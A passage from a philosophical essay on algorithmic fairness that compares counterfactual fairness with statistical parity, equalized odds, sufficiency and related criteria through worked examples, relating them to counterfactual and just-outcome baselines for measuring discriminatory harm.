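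Lily Hu has also raised a problem of circularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a case of harassment. A boss fires a female employee because she rejects his sexual advances. To find out whether he fired her because of her sex, we imagine her as a man. If we suppose that the boss is still attracted to her, he still makes advances and still fires her, so her sex made no difference. If we suppose that he isn't attracted to men, he doesn't make advances or fire her, so her sex was the cause. To choose between these suppositions, we seem to need to know already whether suffering because of someone's sexual attraction to you counts as suffering because of your sex.

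We can answer the factual part of this with a causal model. Changing the employee's sex would not change her boss's orientation, so his orientation stays fixed and his attraction to her changes. But somebody who thinks that harassment out of attraction isn't sex discrimination can accept the model and call the path through attraction fair, so the circularity returns when we choose which paths count as fair. The counterfactual baseline avoids this circularity when we measure her loss, since she would have kept her job without the firing, but not when we ask whether the firing was discrimination.

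In one defense of causal methods, *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) argue that critics overlook what structural models can do. If the model is right, changing the attribute also changes everything it affects, so nobody has to imagine a Black applicant and a white applicant with identical lives. This is a good answer to the complaint about holding all else equal, but a weaker one to the claim that poor schools and heavy policing are part of what race *is* in a given society, because a causal model treats them as separate effects of race.

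Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) address that claim in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They treat race as a high-level abstraction and distinguish what makes up a person's race from what it causes. The temperature of a gas is a familiar abstraction of this kind. It consists in the motion of the gas's molecules, yet it makes sense to say that the temperature made a balloon expand.

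In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that both sides have wrongly assumed that an effect of race must hold all else equal. People classify others by race according to their actual or presumed descent, so a white man arrested in Brownsville is atypical but still white. Researchers can therefore pair either race with any other features and use a single randomized experiment to estimate a range of effects. These run from the effect when the other features are the same for both races to the effect when they vary by race as they do in society.

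Suppose prosecutors charge 60 percent of people arrested in Brownsville and 40 percent of people arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, whatever their race. With location held fixed, race has no effect. But if 80 percent of Black arrestees and 20 percent of white arrestees come from Brownsville, and the rest from the Upper East Side, prosecutors charge 56 percent of Black arrestees (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) and 44 percent of white arrestees (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40), a difference of 12 percentage points. Leavitt found a similar contrast in data from an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning. Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when everything else was equal, but they did when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity.

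Leavitt's approach compares how one decision-maker would respond to two different people, so it doesn't require changing anybody's race. For the same reason, it can't be used to determine how a particular arrestee would have fared otherwise, which is the purpose of both baselines.

### Repairs and replacements

Other researchers accept that causal models are useful but think the definition of counterfactual fairness is wrong. Beigang gives the example of a government department that uses a test of driving ability to predict accidents and decide who gets a licence. A severe visual impairment makes people worse drivers, and because it is a disability, it is also a protected attribute. The prediction would be different without the impairment, which violates counterfactual fairness, but refusing the licence seems fair.

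Beigang proposes instead that a protected attribute may affect a prediction as much as it affects the thing predicted, and no more. He calls this causal relevance fairness:

effect of *A* on the prediction ≤ effect of *A* on the actual outcome.

Suppose the impairment raises a driver's chance of an accident by 20 percentage points. A model is fair if it raises the predicted chance by 20 points, but unfair if it raises it by 30. Counterfactual fairness would allow no increase.

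This fixes the driving case, but it gives up much of what Kusner and colleagues wanted. In their loan example, prejudice among employers makes members of one group more likely to default. Beigang's rule allows the bank to charge them more for that risk, as long as it doesn't exaggerate it. His proposal also counts against Kamishima's view that fairness in machine learning is about harm. Beigang derives the proposal from Eidelson's idea that respecting people includes treating them as individuals, which he takes to mean giving each fact about them the weight it deserves.

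Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, go further and do not change the protected attribute at all. Loftus also helped create counterfactual fairness. An intervention on race assumes that race is modular, meaning that we can alter it without disturbing the other mechanisms in the model, and alter those mechanisms without disturbing race. The three researchers doubt this, because categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace partly define one another. They instead leave every equation in place and use *backtracking* counterfactuals to ask what different starting conditions would have led to a different result for the person as she is.

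In the test example, we keep the applicant's *A* at 1 and ask what *U* she would have needed to pass. Since *X* = *U* − 10, she would have needed at least 75, and she has 70. Someone with *A* = 0 needs only 65. The unfairness now lies in how much higher her *U* must be under the employer's rule, and nobody has to imagine her as a member of another group. Bynum and colleagues turn this into several criteria. One of these requires that the changes that would get a person a given result have the same distribution for her as for the population as a whole.

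This seems a more natural way to describe what is unfair about the cutoff, and it avoids most of the puzzles about changing race. But it moves further from the counterfactual baseline, because it measures what she would have to do to get the job, not how she would have fared without discrimination. The analyst must also decide which starting conditions a person could change. Bynum and colleagues point out that a measure of qualifications may partly reflect access to resources. If the applicant's *U* depends on whether her parents could afford a tutor, she may be unable to gain the other 5 points.

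## Association-based fairness and the just-outcome baseline

To check counterfactual fairness, we have to know or guess how belonging to a group affected the rest of a person's life. Association-based fairness avoids this because its criteria concern only patterns in the records, such as how often a bank approves loans for women and for men. Kamishima pairs these criteria with the just-outcome baseline. That baseline requires specifying a level of wellbeing that each person ought to have, so the pairing works only if we can infer something about that level from patterns in group statistics.

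### Three kinds of independence

Let *S* be the protected attribute, *Y* the fact that matters for the decision (such as whether an applicant is qualified), and Ŷ the program's prediction or decision. Two quantities are independent, written ⊥, if learning one tells us nothing about the other. A vertical bar means "among people who are alike in". In this notation, which Kamishima also uses, the main criteria are:

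- *statistical parity*, Ŷ ⊥ *S*: the program accepts the same share of each group;
- *equalized odds*, Ŷ ⊥ *S* | *Y*: it accepts the same share of each group's qualified members, and the same share of each group's unqualified members;
- *sufficiency*, *Y* ⊥ *S* | Ŷ: the same share of each group's accepted members are qualified, and likewise for rejected members.

Suppose 100 northerners and 100 southerners apply to a university, and 60 of the northerners and 40 of the southerners are qualified. A perfectly accurate selector admits all the qualified applicants and no one else. This meets equalized odds and sufficiency because the selector makes no mistakes about either group. It fails parity because 60 percent of northerners get in but only 40 percent of southerners do.

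To meet parity with the same 100 places, the university could admit 50 from each group: 50 of the 60 qualified northerners, and all 40 qualified southerners plus 10 unqualified ones. Equalized odds then fails because only 83 percent of qualified northerners get in, compared with all qualified southerners. Sufficiency fails because every admitted northerner is qualified, but only 80 percent of admitted southerners are. The table gives the rates for these and some other policies, with northerners first in each pair.

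| Admitted | Qualified who get in | Unqualified who get in | Admitted who are qualified | Rejected who are qualified | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40, no mistakes | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Equalized odds, sufficiency |
| 50 and 50, qualified first | 83%, 100% | 0%, 17% | 100%, 80% | 20%, 0% | Parity |
| 50 and 50, by lottery | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | Parity, equalized odds |
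| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | – | 60%, 40% | Parity, equalized odds |
| 80 and 40, with mistakes | 93%, 70% | 60%, 20% | 70%, 70% | 20%, 20% | Sufficiency |

Parity and equalized odds conflict here because the two groups have different shares of qualified applicants. If *b* is the share of a group that is qualified, and the university admits a share *t* of the qualified and *f* of the unqualified, it admits *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f* of the group. Under equalized odds, *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, so their admission rates differ by (0.6 − 0.4)(*t* − *f*). Parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if *t* = *f*. Being qualified then makes no difference to an applicant's chances, as in a lottery or when the university admits nobody.

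The choice between equalized odds and sufficiency became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, which violates equalized odds. Defenders of the program replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race, as sufficiency requires.

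### Kamishima's versions for individuals

Kamishima turns each criterion into an individual one by also conditioning on *X*, which stands for all of a person's features other than the protected attribute:

- individual statistical parity, Ŷ ⊥ *S* | *X*;
- individual equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ *S* | *Y*, *X*;
- individual sufficiency, *Y* ⊥ *S* | Ŷ, *X*.

Individual statistical parity requires the program to treat people who differ only in their group the same way. Kamishima shows that this is formally equivalent to leaving the protected attribute out of the program. The employer who hires everyone with a test score of at least 65 therefore satisfies it, even though the cutoff violates counterfactual fairness because bad schools lowered one group's scores by 10 points. If the employer lowers that group's pass mark to 55 to correct for the bad schools, the rule becomes counterfactually fair but violates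 individual parity, since two people from different groups who both scored 60 now get different decisions.

Individual parity fits poorly with the pairing of association-based fairness and the just-outcome baseline. It is association-based, but like the Straightforward Account it takes an applicant's schooling as given, so it ignores the past injustice that the just-outcome baseline is supposed to include.

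Individual equalized odds gives the same result for this employer. Individual sufficiency depends on whether applicants with the same score do equally well at the job, which he may be unable to change. If applicants who scored 60 after bad schooling do better at the job than other applicants who scored 60, a program that uses only the score violates individual sufficiency wherever he sets the cutoff.

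The word "individual" is also a little misleading, because all of these criteria compare different people who share the same features, rather than comparing a person with herself in another situation. Kamishima acknowledges that two people rarely match exactly on features such as income, and suggests a looser version that compares people who are nearly alike.

### Two views of the gap between groups

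Someone who treats parity as the mark of a just outcome assumes that group membership would make no difference to people's shares in that outcome. On this view, northerners and southerners should each have half the places. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that parity is equivalent to a measure called demographic population representativity, so the ideal resembles the representative workforce that the Supreme Court declined to require in *Hazelwood*.

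Equalized odds instead treats the recorded *Y* as the right basis for people's shares. If prejudice among employers makes members of one group more likely to default on loans, a bank can meet equalized odds while lending to fewer of them. The recorded *Y* may also be wrong. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) cites evidence that the police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. A program that meets equalized odds for recorded reoffending can therefore still be unfair with respect to actual reoffending.

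In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that the choice of criterion depends on what one assumes about such records. They distinguish the qualities a decision should ideally depend on, which may be impossible to observe, from the measurements used in their place. A university might want to know how determined an applicant is but have only her survey answers. On the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", the measurements are accurate, so 60 northerners and 40 southerners really are qualified. On the one they call "we're all equal", the groups have the same underlying qualities, and the gap comes from the measurements. As a possible example, they cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American university entrance test, work differently for African-American candidates.

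Yeom and Tschantz turn this into a test by objecting to any program whose decisions differ between groups by more than the underlying quality does. If the groups are equal in that quality, a program must have parity to pass. If the measurements are accurate, equalized odds is enough to pass. Satisfying sufficiency does not guarantee a pass under either assumption. In the last row of the table, for instance, the gap in admissions is 40 percentage points, although the gap in qualifications is only 20. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a program can meet this kind of criterion with a gap arbitrarily close to 100 points.

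They also calculate how much parity reduces accuracy when the groups really do differ. Under parity, a program's average accuracy across the two groups can't exceed one minus half the true gap between them. In the university example, that limit is 1 − 0.2/2, or 90 percent. The university reaches it by admitting 50 applicants from each group, qualified applicants first, and makes 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions about each group.

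Because neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, Yeom and Tschantz also propose a compromise in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. If α is one half, the university may admit up to 10 percentage points more northerners than southerners, such as 55% and 45%. This is more realistic, but somebody still has to choose α. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) stresses, in a critique of Friedler and colleagues, that their model makes the underlying qualities unknowable, so anyone who uses it has to rely on assumptions about them.

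### From facts about groups to justice

So far these worldviews concern facts, but a just outcome also depends on values. We might accept that more northerners are qualified and still think this unjust because the north has better schools. Friedler and colleagues allow for this with a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups differ, but the university should treat them as if they didn't because the difference comes from things outside people's control. They combine the two readings into one assumption because the mathematics is the same for both.

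This difference affects the just-outcome baseline. If the measurements are wrong, some southerners are qualified today and ought to have places. If the measurements are right but the schools were unjust, the southerners the university rejected have mainly missed an education, and a place on a course they aren't prepared for may be a poor substitute.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) separates these possibilities by distinguishing people's potential at birth from the abilities they develop. It uses the term "life's bias" for whatever makes abilities differ between groups with the same potential. In an example taken from Reuben Binns, women have repaid their loans less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, in which case the record misrepresents women's ability to repay. Or women may be single parents more often, which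 makes repayment harder. Life's bias explains the gap in the second case and also explains Charlie's weak application.

Whether life's bias is unjust depends on one's theory of justice. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. A luck egalitarian would probably disagree, since children don't choose their parents. Hertweck and colleagues also consider an argument that few fair differences between groups could arise from choice alone. If two groups start with the same potential but their members tend to choose differently, something must be causing the difference, and individuals can hardly be responsible for it.

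This suggests requiring parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap between them comes from measurement error or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues think this is the natural moral extension of Friedler's framework, but they reject it because of two counterexamples.

One involves a painful congenital disorder that shortens lives. All groups have the same natural risk of it, but mothers in the green group have less money because of discrimination and more often live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. Doctors can prevent the disorder by treating the mother during pregnancy, though the child will then have a migraine about once a month. A perfectly accurate test tells them whom to treat. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 green babies need the treatment and 10 in every 1,000 orange ones. To achieve parity, the doctors would have to leave 10 green babies untreated or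 give 10 healthy orange babies migraines, and either choice would hurt those babies without helping anyone.

This case is a particular problem for Kamishima's pairing. In a just society the green group would breathe the same air and both groups would need the treatment equally often, so parity correctly describes the just outcome. But if the doctors impose parity now by withholding treatment, they push the victims of the injustice further below the just-outcome baseline.

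The other counterexample involves rescue drones during a flood. The orange group lives mainly in a densely populated city and the green group mainly in the suburbs. A program that maximizes the number of lives saved sends nearly all the drones to the city, so an orange person is perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green person. Hertweck and colleagues suppose the groups live apart because of harmless preferences, not injustice. They still think fairness requires more equal chances of rescue, because everyone has the same claim to live. They admit this example is less decisive than the one about the disorder, and they would accept a compromise between equal chances and saving the most people. But if they are right, parity can matter even with no past injustice to correct.

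### Equal totals and the people behind them

Parity constrains group totals, whereas a baseline applies to a person. Suppose "we're all equal" is true, and exactly 50 applicants in each group of 100 are qualified. Because of measurement errors, the university wrongly passes 10 northerners and wrongly fails 10 southerners, which produces the recorded 60 and 40. To achieve parity, it adds 10 of the 60 southerners who failed, choosing at random because it can't tell which ones it misjudged. On average, fewer than two of the 10 it adds will be people it misjudged (10 × 10/60 ≈ 1.7). The group total is then right, but on average more than eight of the 10 southerners who should have gained a place still don't have one.

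Yeom and Tschantz describe a more extreme case. Suppose again that half of each group is qualified, and the university admits all the qualified northerners and all the *unqualified* southerners. Both groups get 50 places, so parity holds exactly, but every decision about a southerner is wrong.

These criteria also compare decisions, whereas a baseline compares how well people fare. A loan can harm a borrower who later defaults, and a university place can harm a student who isn't ready for it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related criticism of the standard group criteria and quotes a proposal to consider the weights of outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. It adds that in some situations perhaps none of the standard criteria is morally appropriate.

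Parity seems closer to the just-outcome baseline than to equal treatment. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Mougan, State and colleagues argue that researchers have used parity to represent equal treatment when it measures equal outcomes, and that the two can differ. That supports Kamishima's choice of an outcome-based baseline for parity, but an equal outcome isn't necessarily just.

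### Levelling down

These criteria all require rates to be equal, but not high, so the university can satisfy parity, and even equalized odds, by admitting nobody. Friedler and colleagues rule out such trivial solutions by requiring a program to use every available decision at least once. But a university that admitted one northerner and one southerner would pass this test and still meet parity.

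Lippert-Rasmussen gives a less extreme example, in a country with as many Spanish speakers as English speakers. A company that hires purely on qualifications takes on 400 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers. If it insists on equal numbers, it sometimes has to pass over better applicants, its business suffers, and it hires only 180 from each group. That leaves 20 fewer Spanish speakers with jobs than if it had hired purely on qualifications.

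He uses this to distinguish two meanings of "disadvantage". On the relative view, a rule disadvantages a group if the gap between that group and others is larger with the rule than without it. On the absolute view, a rule disadvantages a group if the group would have been better off without it. Hiring on qualifications disadvantages Spanish speakers only on the relative view, and requiring equal numbers disadvantages them only on the absolute view. Parity fits the relative view, but "worse off" in the harm-based account is absolute, whichever baseline we use.

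Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a widespread problem. Programmers typically choose one rate, such as the share of cancers that a screening program detects, and equalize it across groups while losing as little overall accuracy as possible. They can do this by improving the rate for the group that does worse, lowering it for the group that does better, or both. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to lowering it when this doesn't help the other group. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", because the programmers end up acting as if only equality mattered without having defended that view.

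Suppose a program detects 90 percent of cancers in one group and 70 percent in another. Lowering the first group's rate to 70 percent makes the rates equal, but 20 more of every 100 people with cancer in that group go undiagnosed. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. If the minimum is 85 percent, the programmers have to improve detection for the second group by at least 15 points and have no reason to worsen it for the first.

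A minimum rate comes much closer to a just-outcome baseline because it sets a level that people ought to have, and we can say how far a group falls below it. But we can't determine from the statistics whether to set it at 85 percent or 95. For that we need a theory of justice, or at least a view about what a health service owes its patients. We also can't tell from the minimum which patients should have had a diagnosis.

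### Must a just outcome show independence?

A perfectly accurate selector fails parity whenever the groups differ, as in the university example. Hedden thinks this alone is a good reason to deny that fairness requires parity, since a program that predicts everyone's behaviour correctly isn't unfair just because the groups behave differently. He then argues that nearly all the other statistical criteria are also unnecessary for fairness, even when the groups have the same proportion of positive cases.

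In his example, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its probability of landing heads. Chance also decides whether the person goes to room A or room B. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the probability is above one half. Suppose room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and eight with coins marked 0.125, while room B has ten with coins marked 0.6 and ten with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as expected, each room gets ten heads.

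| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Tails people wrongly predicted heads | 30% | 40% |
| Heads people wrongly predicted tails | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among heads predictions | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among tails predictions | 87.5% | 60% |

The program violates parity, equalized odds and sufficiency for the yes-or-no predictions, but it's hard to see how it is unfair to anybody. It uses the only relevant fact about each person and ignores which room they are in. The only criterion it satisfies is calibration, which requires that among people with a given score, the share of actual positives equals that score in every group. Calibration is sufficiency for the scores themselves, plus the requirement that the scores be accurate.

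Hedden's argument is mainly about predictions, and he allows that a fair program can operate in an unjust society. He says the best response may then be to make different decisions with the same predictions, or to change something else, for example through reparations or the tax system. We can extend his example to just outcomes by giving a prize to everyone the program predicts will get heads. Room A then gets 12 prizes and room B only ten, and nobody seems to have a complaint. Hedden says that adding payoffs would introduce no unfairness of the relevant kind. If so, a just outcome doesn't have to show parity.

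But people were assigned to the rooms by chance, so if we repeated the whole process many times, each room would do equally well on average. Gaps between races or sexes persist across generations, which is why people suspect injustice. Hedden acknowledges that his rooms differ from social groups in ways like this. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. His example shows that a just outcome *can* lack independence, but it gives less support to the claim that a just society would have large and lasting gaps between its races.

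Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's example leaves out what is morally troubling about most predictions. We can find a coin's probability of heads by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often he reoffends, so it relies on data about people who resemble him. They argue that judging him by other people's behaviour is pro tanto wrong because it violates his right to be treated as an individual. They conclude that criteria such as equalized odds may still be necessary for predictions of this kind, even if not for predictions about coins.

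This reply shows that Hedden's conclusion about coins doesn't automatically apply to people, but it leaves a lot to prove. In another version of Hedden's example, the program predicts something like reoffending from ordinary data, and chance again divides the people into two rooms. Equalized odds can fail between those rooms too, and the failure still doesn't look unfair. A defender of equalized odds therefore has to explain why it applies to races but not to rooms. The obvious explanation is that race is socially salient and has a history of injustice, but this again relies on facts about society that the statistics leave out.

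Hedden grants that violating a criterion may be evidence of unfairness. Parity seems to deserve about the same role. If northerners get 60 percent of the places year after year, we have a reason to look for bad schools or biased tests, but we can't say what any southerner ought to have until we know what we find.

### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to parity

Kamishima's proposal assumes that counterfactual fairness and association-based fairness differ enough to match different baselines. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) deny this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They offer one proof from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) and one in the other direction.

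In one direction, they argue that every counterfactually fair prediction satisfies parity. Their proof assumes that the background variables *U*, the causes that the model doesn't explain, are independent of the protected attribute. In the earlier hiring example, the counterfactually fair rule was to hire everyone whose *U*, the score without the effect of bad schools, was at least 65. If half of each group has a *U* that high, the rule hires half of each group, which satisfies parity.

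Without the assumption, parity can fail. Suppose one group consists largely of immigrants admitted for their skills, so that 60 percent of its members reach 65, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. The employer's rule is still counterfactually fair, because changing someone's group in the model does not change *U*, but the two groups get jobs at different rates. Kusner and colleagues had already discussed conditions under which their criterion leads to parity, and they called the criterion a "counterfactual analog of demographic parity".

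In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter argue that anyone can turn a program that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. They call the program's output the background variable and add a new program that repeats it. The output has the same distribution in both groups, so it meets the assumption that the background variable is independent of group. Changing someone's group in this model doesn't change the background variable, so it doesn't change the prediction either. They call the model trivial and say they are free to build whatever causal model they like.

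In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who helped create counterfactual fairness, accepts the argument that it implies parity in a special case but rejects the argument that parity implies counterfactual fairness. He objects that calling a number a background cause doesn't make it one. He also notes that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to parity. If the employer corrects for bad schools but not for an applicant's choice of mathematics courses, her group will still score 3 points lower on average, and fewer of its members will pass.

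In Silva's counterexample, a person's rating is the number of standard deviations their score is above or below their group's average. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 when *A* = 0 and 60 when *A* = 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A woman with *A* = 1 who scores 80 then has a rating of +2. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds.

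Whether she would also have had a rating of +2 with *A* = 0 depends on how strongly a person's score in one group correlates with the score she would have got in the other. If the correlation is perfect, she would have scored 90, and her rating would still be +2. If it is only 0.5, we should expect her to have scored about 80, for a rating of +1, and the program isn't counterfactually fair. Nobody can measure this correlation, because nobody takes the test both as a member of the group and as a non-member. According to Silva, even a perfect experiment couldn't determine it.

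Parity does imply counterfactual fairness in some models, such as one in which membership of a group lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Silva argues that this implication depends mostly on the strong causal assumptions in such a model. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves cite a proof by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a program can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair when someone else has specified the causal model. Silva therefore seems right about what matters here, because if we may invent the model afterwards, we learn almost nothing from the result about how any real person would otherwise have fared.

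If the two criteria had been equivalent, at least one half of Kamishima's pairing would have been wrong, because criteria that always agree can't correspond to baselines that sometimes disagree. The two baselines disagree about the emigrant, whom discrimination left better off than he would otherwise have been but worse off than he ought to be.

A more limited implication still holds, namely that if two groups would be alike except for the effects of belonging to them, undoing all those effects gives both groups the same share of jobs. We would expect the same pattern in a just outcome where membership makes no difference, which helps explain why counterfactual fairness sometimes looks closer to the just-outcome baseline than to the counterfactual one. But we can't infer from the shares which people should be hired. If the causal model is right, counterfactual fairness implies that the applicant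 who scored 60 should have the job, because her *U* is 70 and the cutoff is 65, whereas parity determines only how many people from her group should be hired.
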